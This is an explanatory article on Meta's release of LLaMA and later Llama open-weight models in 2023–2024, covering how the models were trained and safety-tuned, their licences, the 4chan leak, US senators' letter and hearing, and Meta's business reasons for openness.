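# Meta's release of open model weights and the response of AI safety strategists, 2023–2024

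## What are open weights, and which models did Meta release?

Between February 2023 and July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released copies of four successive generations of its large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It intended the first, LLaMA, only for researchers who applied, but copies soon leaked. It offered the next three (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) to nearly anyone who accepted a licence, and it called the largest Llama 3.1 model the first "frontier-level" open-source model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models on servers they controlled and let people use them only remotely.

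The releases mattered to people who work on AI safety because many of their proposals assumed that only a few organisations would have the strongest models and could agree, among themselves or with governments, to hold back. Such agreements are less effective when anyone can copy a model. How much less depends partly on exactly what Meta published and on what terms.

### From a file of numbers to a chatbot

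A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and adding it to the text. It calculates each prediction from the text so far and billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. To set the weights, a training program runs the model over existing text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After training on a trillion tokens or more, the weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model or train it further on text they choose.

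The hardware needed to run a model depends largely on its size. A model's name usually gives its number of weights, so a 7B model has about seven billion. At two bytes per weight, a common format, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. Meta wrote in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that it had cut this to one byte per weight so that the model would fit on a single server, but acknowledged that a model of this size was still hard for the average developer to use. Smaller models are much easier to run. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had run a 70B model on an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, and he expected the 8B model to run comfortably on consumer hardware.

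Making the weights is the expensive part, and people who download them don't pay for it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that training their 65B model took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips. For the 405B model, Meta's Llama Team reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), almost fifty times the total for the largest Llama 2 model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the number used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token gives the same figure, since 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

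Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse harmful requests. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described in some detail how Meta turned its base models into chat models.

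Annotators first wrote prompts and good replies to them, and Meta trained the model to produce the replies. Some replies were refusals, such as one that declines a request for a brutal "roast" full of swearing and suggests constructive feedback instead. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a fairly small, clean set worked better than the millions available from third parties.

The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two replies from different variants of the model and picked the better one, over 1.4 million times in all. Meta used these choices to train a separate scoring model, the reward model, by minimising a quantity whose basic form is

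loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score the reward model gives a reply, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the reply the annotator preferred scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Minimising the loss therefore trains the reward model to give higher scores to the replies annotators prefer. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might count as helpful but are not safe. The chat model then wrote several replies to each prompt, the reward models scored them, and Meta trained the chat model further on the best. Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model this way, adding a second training algorithm for the later ones.

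The resulting refusals are in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can apply the same training methods with examples of compliance instead of refusals. If Meta has also published the base model, they can start from a version that has had no safety training. For Llama 3, the Llama Team filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe material before training began, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* places the model's safety mitigations mainly in the later training.

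### What a developer can no longer do

A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, and every request passes through them. As long as nobody else has a copy of the model, the developer can record what people ask, block an account, filter the answers, quickly replace the model with one that resists a newly discovered trick, or switch it off.

Once Meta releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor the copies other people run. Meta advertised this as a benefit, telling developers they could run Llama 3.1 on their own premises, in the cloud or on a laptop, "all without sharing data with Meta". Updates also become voluntary. Meta can publish a safer version, but the old files keep working, and someone who prefers the old behaviour has no reason to change. For the same reason, Meta mostly cannot withdraw a model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Kyle Mitchell, 2024), a line-by-line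 comparison of the two licences, shows that both require users to delete the model if Meta terminates their licence, but Meta cannot delete the copies itself and has no technical means of checking that users have done so.

Once Meta releases a model's weights, it can prohibit certain uses in writing but cannot refuse service. When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools, Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta, replied that any such use was unauthorised and against the company's acceptable use policy. *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said the policy "has no teeth". This seems right about armies and anonymous users, but it is probably too strong about companies. A firm that sells a product built on Llama can be found and has something to lose in a Californian court,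 where the Llama 3.1 licence requires disputes to be heard.

Some control also remains when people rent a model instead of downloading it. Cloud companies that host Llama can monitor their customers and cut them off, and Meta can do the same with users of its own assistant, Meta AI. Meta gave everyone else advice and tools. In its April 2024 announcement of Llama 3, Meta (2024) recommended that developers check all inputs and outputs. It also supplied Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, though anyone running a private copy of Llama can leave this filter out.

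Meta kept full control only over whether to release a model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues trained a 34B version of Llama 2 but left it out of the release because they had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

### The four releases

Sizes and token counts in the table come from Meta's papers and, for the original Llama 3, from its announcement.

| Release | Sizes | Training tokens | Form of access | Base model included? |
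|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1.0 trillion (7B, 13B); 1.4 trillion (33B, 65B) | By application, case by case, for non-commercial research | Yes, and no chat version |
| Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2.0 trillion | Download after giving contact details and accepting a licence; commercial use allowed | Yes, alongside chat versions |
| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Over 15 trillion | As for Llama 2 | Yes, alongside instruction-tuned versions |
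| Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 15.6 trillion (405B); about 15 trillion (8B, 70B) | Download after accepting a licence; commercial use allowed | Yes, alongside instruction-tuned versions |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is about Llama 3.1, which it calls "Llama 3" for short. It also says Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, while the Llama 2 paper says 2.0 trillion. The table uses the Llama 2 paper's figure because that paper documents the model.

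Outsiders could already get the weights of some large language models before LLaMA. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues listed BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and OPT among them, but judged that none could compete with the better closed models of the day. Meta planned to restrict access to LLaMA far more than it did for later models. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it said it would decide on access case by case for academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories, partly to prevent misuse. Five months later, Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as free for research and commercial use. The remaining restriction on access was a form in which Meta asked people downloading Llama 2, and later Llama 3, to share their contact information and agree to the licence (Meta, 2024).

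### The licences

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the contract for the first release, allowed use of the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". Researchers could not transfer this permission without Meta's written consent. The agreement prohibited commercial, military or surveillance use of the model or data it had produced. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice, even if the user had done nothing wrong.

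Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 under three main conditions, one of which was an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a ban on illegal activity, including terrorism and the exploitation of children. Meta's bans extend well beyond crime. The Llama 3 version, for example, rules out military use, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure.

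Another condition required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users to request a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) observed that this seemed to put Llama 2 off limits to a few of Meta's social media rivals, including Snapchat, with 750 million users. The licence text that Meta posted with the model applies the threshold to the calendar month before the Llama 2 release date, so a start-up that grew past 700 million users later would not need new permission for that version. The clause therefore applies only to a short list of companies that were already above the threshold in mid-2023, and it has little to do with safety.

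The last condition prohibited using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2. This ruled out distilling Llama 2 into rival models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies could still build products on Llama 2.

Meta repeated the ban for Llama 3 and dropped it for Llama 3.1, as Mitchell noted. Meta presented the change as a selling point, since developers could now use the 405B model to generate training data for smaller ones. The Llama 3.1 licence kept Llama 3's naming requirement but tightened the wording. Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The licence also kept an acceptable use policy and the clause on 700 million users, with the clause's date moved to the new release.

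By 2024 Meta had given up most of its legal and practical power to recall a model. The LLaMA licence was expressly revocable. The licences for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 do not contain the word "revocable", and Meta may terminate them only if the user breaks the terms or sues it over intellectual property in the models. A user who does neither can keep using the model even if Meta comes to regret the release.

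### Why the Open Source Initiative objected

Meta called Llama 2 and its successors "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of that term for software, told Meta to stop. Under the OSI's definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). The OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the Llama 2 licence breaks point 5 by limiting commercial use by some companies, and point 6 through its acceptable use policy. The OSI described what Meta had released as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

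The OSI's second objection is to the licence's ban on harmful uses. It argues that nobody can tell in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux, the open-source operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because no licence had excluded those fields. Meta's policy restricts work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might do a great deal of good. The OSI added that even a duty to obey the law causes problems when laws differ between countries or are unjust. Lifting such restrictions has both benefits and risks for safety, since a licence that met the OSI's definition could not forbid weapons development either.

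Others made the same distinction in a friendlier tone. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, praised Llama 2 for having Meta's most permissive licence yet, but in the same post accused the company of spreading misinformation by calling the model open source. The Decoder reproduced the post in *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

After Meta released Llama 3.1, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) repeated both points in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It agreed with the Free Software Foundation, an older campaigning body, that the Llama 3.1 licence also denies users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. The OSI also objected that newer Llama licences exclude people in the European Union, though the Llama 3.1 licence has no such clause.

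"Open-weight" is the more exact description of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The term means that anyone may download the weights, apart from exceptions like Meta's, and does not cover the training data or the code. Meta disclosed less about its training data after the first release. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues named every source of LLaMA's training text and its share, from the web archive CommonCrawl at 67 per cent down to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange at 2 per cent. The Llama 2 paper mentions only a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 paper breaks the mix down by subject, with about half general knowledge and a quarter mathematics and reasoning, but does not list the sources.

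## How did LLaMA leak, and what did US senators ask of Meta?

Meta began taking applications for access to LLaMA on 24 February 2023. By 3 March, someone had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, for anyone to download. Three months later, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to prevent the leak. Six weeks after their letter, Meta released the next version to the public for free.

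### How the weights got out

Meta sent each approved applicant a link to the files. Reddit users cited in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* claimed that the company granted access without much questioning, though anonymous comments are weak evidence.

A 4chan user called "llamanon" then posted the 7B and 65B models as a torrent, in a thread for people testing chatbots' role-playing abilities. People downloading a torrent share pieces of it with one another, so a company has no central server to shut down. Accounts of the date differ by a day. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, while The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* give Friday 3 March.

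The torrent link soon appeared on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone proposed adding it through a pull request, a suggested change that outsiders can submit and other visitors can read whether or not the project's owner accepts it. The stated purpose was to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The change placed the link alongside Meta's application form, apparently to mock the application process.

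Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, helped the files spread further. In an interview he published under his username, shawwn (2023), he said he had started the torrent, found it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link Meta had sent the leaker, who had included it by accident. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second and told others how to do the same. Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service with free downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model from there.

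Presser thought that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from or whether the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the files with the official version and said they were genuine.

The leaked files contained a base model rather than a ready-made chatbot, and running it took some technical skill. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the "number one constraint", since most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. The smallest version initially needed close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, but over the first weekend people used a compression tool to fit it onto a single RTX 3060, a card made for home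 computers. A researcher also ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second.

### Meta's response to the leak

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Nellis reported for Reuters, in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, that Meta said it did not plan to change that strategy.

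Meanwhile, Meta tried to get copies taken down. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI model host Hugging Face, published one of its requests and cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, llama-dl (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the repository so often that GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This probably made LLaMA harder to find, but could not affect the torrent or the copies already on people's computers. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to keep the model restricted had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

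### The first arguments about harm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Meta for distributing LLaMA at all. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," he wrote on Twitter. "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea." (Phishing is tricking people into revealing passwords or bank details.) Meta had not strictly open-sourced LLaMA, but his criticism still applies to its plan, which relied on every approved applicant keeping the files private.

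In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a wave of abuse was coming. People had been predicting one for some time, they wrote, yet there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use. They did not count students cheating with ChatGPT or websites filling up with AI-written spam as malicious. They also pointed to research showing that people could get around the filters on closed models, so keeping a model on a company's servers did not obviously make it safe. They worried most about a model holding a personalised, persuasive conversation with its victim, and less about cheaper mass-produced messages.

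Ladish and those who disagreed with him both took personalised deception seriously. They differed only over whether releasing LLaMA would make it much more common. In March 2023 neither side had much evidence. Few people had been able to run a capable model privately, so the lack of documented cases was only limited evidence of what people would do once they could.

Some people welcomed the leak. Di Ferrante thought open systems were a net good because they prevented a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, partly because criminals tend to lack the talent and patience to use a language model well. But he admitted that someone could connect a model to a telephone and have it try nonstop to trick grandmothers out of their bank details.

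Biderman objected to the leak on grounds of trust. She told The Verge that if people ignore the terms on which a company shares its research, relations between researchers and the public become more adversarial and it gets harder to release anything. On this view, companies might respond to the leak by sharing less, but Meta shared more.

### The letter of 6 June

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), and Hawley was its senior Republican. The subcommittee had heard testimony on AI from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, three weeks before the letter.

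The senators acknowledged several arguments for openness. They wrote that open-source software could be an "extraordinary resource" for science, and that many experts argued "compellingly" that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They accepted that access to the full model allows research that is harder to do on closed systems such as GPT-4. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the dominant firms.

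The senators' case against Meta was that a developer can update a centralised model when people abuse it, while a model like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once it is public. They qualified the claim about centralised models with the words "at least at this stage of technology's development", and noted that criminals had already misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud.

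The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They thought the leak was predictable and Meta should have planned for it. They cited the published paper and model card (a short document describing a model), which included bias measurements but little about preventing abuse. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4.

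This evidence shows that Meta published no such assessment, but not that it made none, which is presumably why the senators wrote "appears" and made it the subject of their first question. Meta had clearly thought about misuse to some extent, since it gave this as a reason for restricting access. But Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, gave a different reason on social media. The last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, he wrote, "people threw vitriol at our face". He meant Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts. It invented research papers, and Meta took it offline in November 2022 after three days of criticism. If LeCun was right, Meta introduced the application form at least partly to avoid another public row, which may help explain why it did so little to stop the files spreading.

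The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT to show how little Meta had done to restrict its model's answers. They wrote that ChatGPT, for example, refused to write a note in which the writer poses as the reader's son, says he is in trouble and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

The comparison is accurate but limited, because it is between a base model and a finished chat product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while Meta had given LLaMA no safety training. Safety training would have made casual misuse harder, though a determined fraudster could have removed the refusals with further training.

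The senators had little evidence that LLaMA had caused harm. They cited people who had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took down because it gave incorrect and troubling responses. Neither example involved a crime. Their strongest example of abuse was pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from another company, but they seem to have misread a source about these. They wrote that such images "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time", whereas the headline of the article they cited says that 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic.

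### The nine questions

The senators gave Meta until 15 June, nine days, to answer the following questions, shortened here:

1. What risk assessments did Meta make, before the release, of LLaMA reaching people it had not authorised? How many researchers did it approve, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against the model spreading?
2. What has it done since to limit the damage, including tracking fraud on its own platforms and sending takedown notices?
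3. What did it do during and after training to prevent uses such as fraud and cybercrime?
4. Has it changed its policies on sharing models, and what has it learned?
5. Did it consider safer ways of giving researchers access, such as letting them use the model remotely on Meta's servers?
6. Does it have policies or guidelines on when a model should not be available to the public?
7. How does it evaluate risks before a public release, and can it publish the documentation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4?
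8. Did it train LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp?
9. When does it use people's personal data for AI research?

Most of these questions were about LLaMA, which Meta could no longer get back. Question 6 mattered more for what came next, because in it the senators asked whether there was any model Meta would decline to release. They suggested that Meta could limit access to any model that was "highly capable of performing particular tasks" or that had more than a certain number of parameters.

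A limit on size is much easier to apply, because a developer knows how many parameters a model has before training begins. But size is a poor guide to ability. Meta reported that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many tests. A limit of 100 billion parameters would therefore have covered GPT-3 but not the smaller model that did better on those tests. A limit on capability avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which tasks matter and test models on them before release.

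Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the senators. If it answered them privately, the public never learned from that answer whether Meta had the kind of rule described in question 6.

### Did the letter threaten open-source AI?

Several people in the industry and in universities thought so. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that the letter was a "nasty gram" with an unstated "or else". He expected lawmakers to regulate open source without passing a law, by putting pressure on the companies that host open models or do business with their makers.

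William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was "running scared" and acting through OpenAI, much as it had once attacked Linux. Neither offered evidence of coordination. Closed developers stood to gain from restrictions on open models, but the senators had their own reasons to question Meta, and they had raised the dangers of concentration in their letter.

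Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but argued that it was not an "unacceptable risk" because the model was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than the open models already available. He preferred regulating the technology's uses to regulating its availability. His defence works well for LLaMA but gets weaker as open models approach the frontier, because it depends partly on their being less capable than the best closed models.

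Manning also doubted that withholding LLaMA would have changed much. A research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better. This is a fair point about the long run, but LLaMA was available first, and Falcon's makers might not have released their model if Meta had kept LLaMA closed.

Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was reproducing LLaMA's training data for an open project, dismissed the senators' worry about spam. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system and said spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. He is probably right about bulk email, but his argument is weaker for the personalised fraud that Ladish had warned about, where a message tailored to one victim may be worth the extra cost.

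### What the letter achieved

The letter did not stop or visibly delay Meta's next release. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it to VentureBeat, but that week he told staff at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". A week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report by the news site The Information that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA for businesses. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July.

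Goldman's account suggests that the leak influenced the decision more than the senators did. Researchers and companies who wanted to use LLaMA wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who were surprised by the volume of requests. They began holding weekly calls about whether to release the next model openly. Some executives feared the legal consequences if someone used the model for hacking, and Goldman writes that the senators' criticism added to the case against an open release. Zuckerberg heard both sides and, according to LeCun, made the final decision himself.

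Llama 2 was closer in one respect to the kind of release the senators wanted. Meta published chat versions with safety training, described that training at length, and held back the 34B model. These steps partly address questions 3 and 7. The letter probably did not prompt most of these steps, because six weeks was a short time for so much safety training. It may have affected how much Meta published about this work, but there is no direct evidence of this.

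The senators had asked whether Meta could give researchers something safer than a full copy of the model. Meta instead responded to the leak by offering full copies to almost everyone. The senators' letter had no legal force, and US law at the time did not require Meta to justify the release to Congress beforehand.

### The hearing a week after Llama 2

Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on 25 July to gather proposals for legislation. The official record, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how much their concerns differed. Blumenthal wanted a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development, which gives some support to Thierer's suspicion that the senators would go further than a letter. Hawley said the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Restricting open models might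 reduce the dangers Blumenthal described but make the corporate control Hawley feared more likely.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his opening statement that companies should have to put new models through rigorous safety tests before releasing them. Outside experts, including national security specialists in government, would carry out some of the tests. But he warned that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely. This is a bigger problem for open weights than for a closed model, because Meta would discover the bad behaviours after it had already given out copies of the model.

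Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted the law to require companies to recall systems that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He also proposed a kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers. Both measures depend on someone being able to withdraw the model, so neither would work once a developer had published the weights.

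Blumenthal asked about threats to the next election, and Amodei recommended watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, pointed out that not everyone would obey a law requiring them, since model weights were already public. Training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, he said, but someone could cheaply tune a published one to behave like an internet troll. He told the senators that he didn't know how to fix this.

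When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio said one immediate step was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could prevent such releases because very few companies could build the models. Russell then said he supported the other two witnesses' remarks and moved on to disinformation.

Bengio's proposal works only while there are few capable developers and governments can reach all of them. The Emirati model already made the second condition hard to meet. William Falcon had asked in June what US officials could do about it: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" Bengio called for international coordination in the same testimony, but a rule that bound only American companies would have left foreign developers free to publish. It could still have delayed the release of the most capable models if the best foreign developers were well behind.

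## Why did Meta give its models away?

Zuckerberg gave investors commercial reasons for openness on an earnings call on 26 April 2023, before the senators wrote to him. He said that Meta had only really made LLaMA available to researchers and that he hoped to make much of its later work "even more open" (Rev, 2023). Fifteen months later, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, he also argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer than closed ones. The commercial argument is stronger, but it holds only while Meta makes its money from something other than the models.

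### Meta sells advertisements

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in $38.3 billion of the $39.1 billion total in the second quarter of 2024 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so if they published the weights, any company with enough computers could sell access to the same models for less. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power along with the software that runs on it. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that Meta was in a different position because it was "not selling a cloud computing service".

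Meta had for years published designs and software that its products rely on, while keeping the code of Facebook and Instagram private. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), held on 1 February 2024, Zuckerberg included the Llama models in what Meta could publish. He said that turning a model into a product still took a lot of work, and that Meta had data and product features its competitors lacked, so publishing the model would give away little of its advantage.

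Meta did want some money from Llama. In the April 2024 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Meta expected to earn much from cloud companies that hosted the model. Zuckerberg said he didn't know how significant the sums would be, but he thought Meta should get a share if Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama. He said this was why the licence required the largest companies, those with more than 700 million users, to ask permission. By his account, the clause was mostly about cloud companies, although it had looked like a way to exclude Snapchat.

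In the spring of 2023, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, expected Amazon to profit from hosting Meta's free models, and suggested a licence that would stop big cloud companies from taking the business. He also noted that Meta had released four AI projects in a few months under four different licences, which he took as a sign that it sensed an opportunity but wasn't yet sure how to use it.

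### Cheap models are good for a social network

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers get cheaper, people buy more of them and then need more ink, so a company that sells ink wants printers to be cheap. After the release of Llama 3.1, the AI policy writer Dean Ball applied this idea to Meta in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that because Meta doesn't make its money by selling models, it makes sense for the company to turn them into a commodity, which many suppliers sell at a low price.

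Thompson had already explained how Meta could profit from giving its models away. Meta sells advertising space next to things its users post. If AI makes it cheap to produce pictures, videos and text, much of the output will end up on Facebook and Instagram, whichever company's model produced it. He therefore thought Meta didn't need to own the best model, as long as many models were available.

A free model also puts downward pressure on the price of closed ones. OpenAI alone decides what to charge for GPT-4o, though it has to take its competitors into account. Any cloud company that meets Meta's terms can host Llama 3.1 405B, and Ball expected competition between hosts to lower the price over time. A customer who finds the two models about equally good has less reason to pay OpenAI a large margin, which leaves OpenAI with less money for its next model.

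Whether Meta wanted to hurt its rivals in this way is harder to establish. Zuckerberg did not include it among the strategic benefits he listed for investors in February 2024. He did tell them that other open models would be available anyway, and he told Patel that with competitive models around, Meta wasn't giving away "some kind of crazy advantage". These remarks explain why Meta would lose little by releasing a model, but not why a release would be worth doing. Outsiders could sensibly infer the effect on competitors' prices, which would exist whether or not Meta intended it.

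### What outside developers give back

Most of the benefits Zuckerberg did list came from work done outside Meta. His favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, manufacturers built their supply chains around them, and larger volumes brought prices down. He told Patel that this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

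PyTorch, Meta's free software toolkit for building AI models, also helped the company, because Meta's engineers could easily adopt what outside researchers invented using the same toolkit. Zuckerberg expected the same from Llama. He told Patel that if outsiders found a way to run the models 10 per cent more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions of dollars, because it planned to spend tens of billions or more on training and running them. In early 2025 he added that chip makers would tune their products for a widely used model, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*.

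The Llama licences don't oblige anyone to share improvements, so Meta depends on people choosing to publish them, as many do. Within days of the LLaMA leak, hobbyists had compressed the smallest version to fit on a home graphics card, which is the kind of saving Zuckerberg had in mind. But ways to run a model more cheaply are easier to pass back to Meta than better models are. A hospital that trains Llama on its own records, for example, gets a more useful system but has no reason to share it with Meta.

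The other benefit Zuckerberg cited was recruitment. Researchers like to work on systems that other people will use, and he told investors that openness helped Meta hire the best researchers.

### Apple and the fear of another gatekeeper

Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls. Zuckerberg complained to Patel that these companies take a share of Meta's revenue and, worse in his view, sometimes forbid it to launch a feature. He feared that a few companies with closed models would gain the same power over anyone building AI products. In the July essay he called his experience with Apple formative and cited it as a major reason he believed in open systems. M.G. Siegler, in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, was struck that Zuckerberg would attack Apple by name in writing.

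This explains why Meta would build its own model but not why it would publish it, since a private model would have protected it from OpenAI just as well. Zuckerberg gave a reason for publishing on the earnings call of 31 July 2024. He said that models are "ecosystems" and not isolated pieces of software that Meta could develop alone. If most developers and chip makers built for a competitor's model, Meta's would fall behind for lack of good tools, and Meta might have to rely on the competitor. Meta hoped that giving Llama away would make it the model everyone built for.

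Siegler pointed out that Zuckerberg didn't explain in the essay how Meta would make money from AI. Zuckerberg had told investors in February that Meta usually waits until a service has hundreds of millions of users before thinking about income from it. Insofar as Meta had a plan, it was to use AI to make its apps more engaging, improve its advertisements and let businesses answer customers automatically on WhatsApp.

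Meta's policy of releasing its models could change. Patel asked whether Meta would still publish a safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He said the calculation would get trickier if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would then be making a commodity of what it sold. He didn't think this had happened yet. For anyone planning around Meta's behaviour, this condition matters more than his enthusiasm for openness, because Meta would have a financial reason to stop releasing its models if they became valuable enough.

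### The Linux analogy

Zuckerberg began the essay with the history of Unix, an operating system that the big technology companies each developed in their own closed version. Linux, an open alternative, was popular at first because it was free and anyone could modify it. Over time it also became more advanced and secure, and it now runs most cloud servers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. He predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but this did not happen.

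The obvious objection to comparing Llama with Linux is that Llama comes without its source. Linux programmers publish source code, the readable instructions from which a computer builds the working program. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the training data and the software that turns it into weights, and Meta published neither the data nor the complete training software for Llama 3.1. A student could rebuild Linux on a home computer, but few people could have retrained Llama even with the data and software. Meta reported that training the three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of chip time, which is over three months on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

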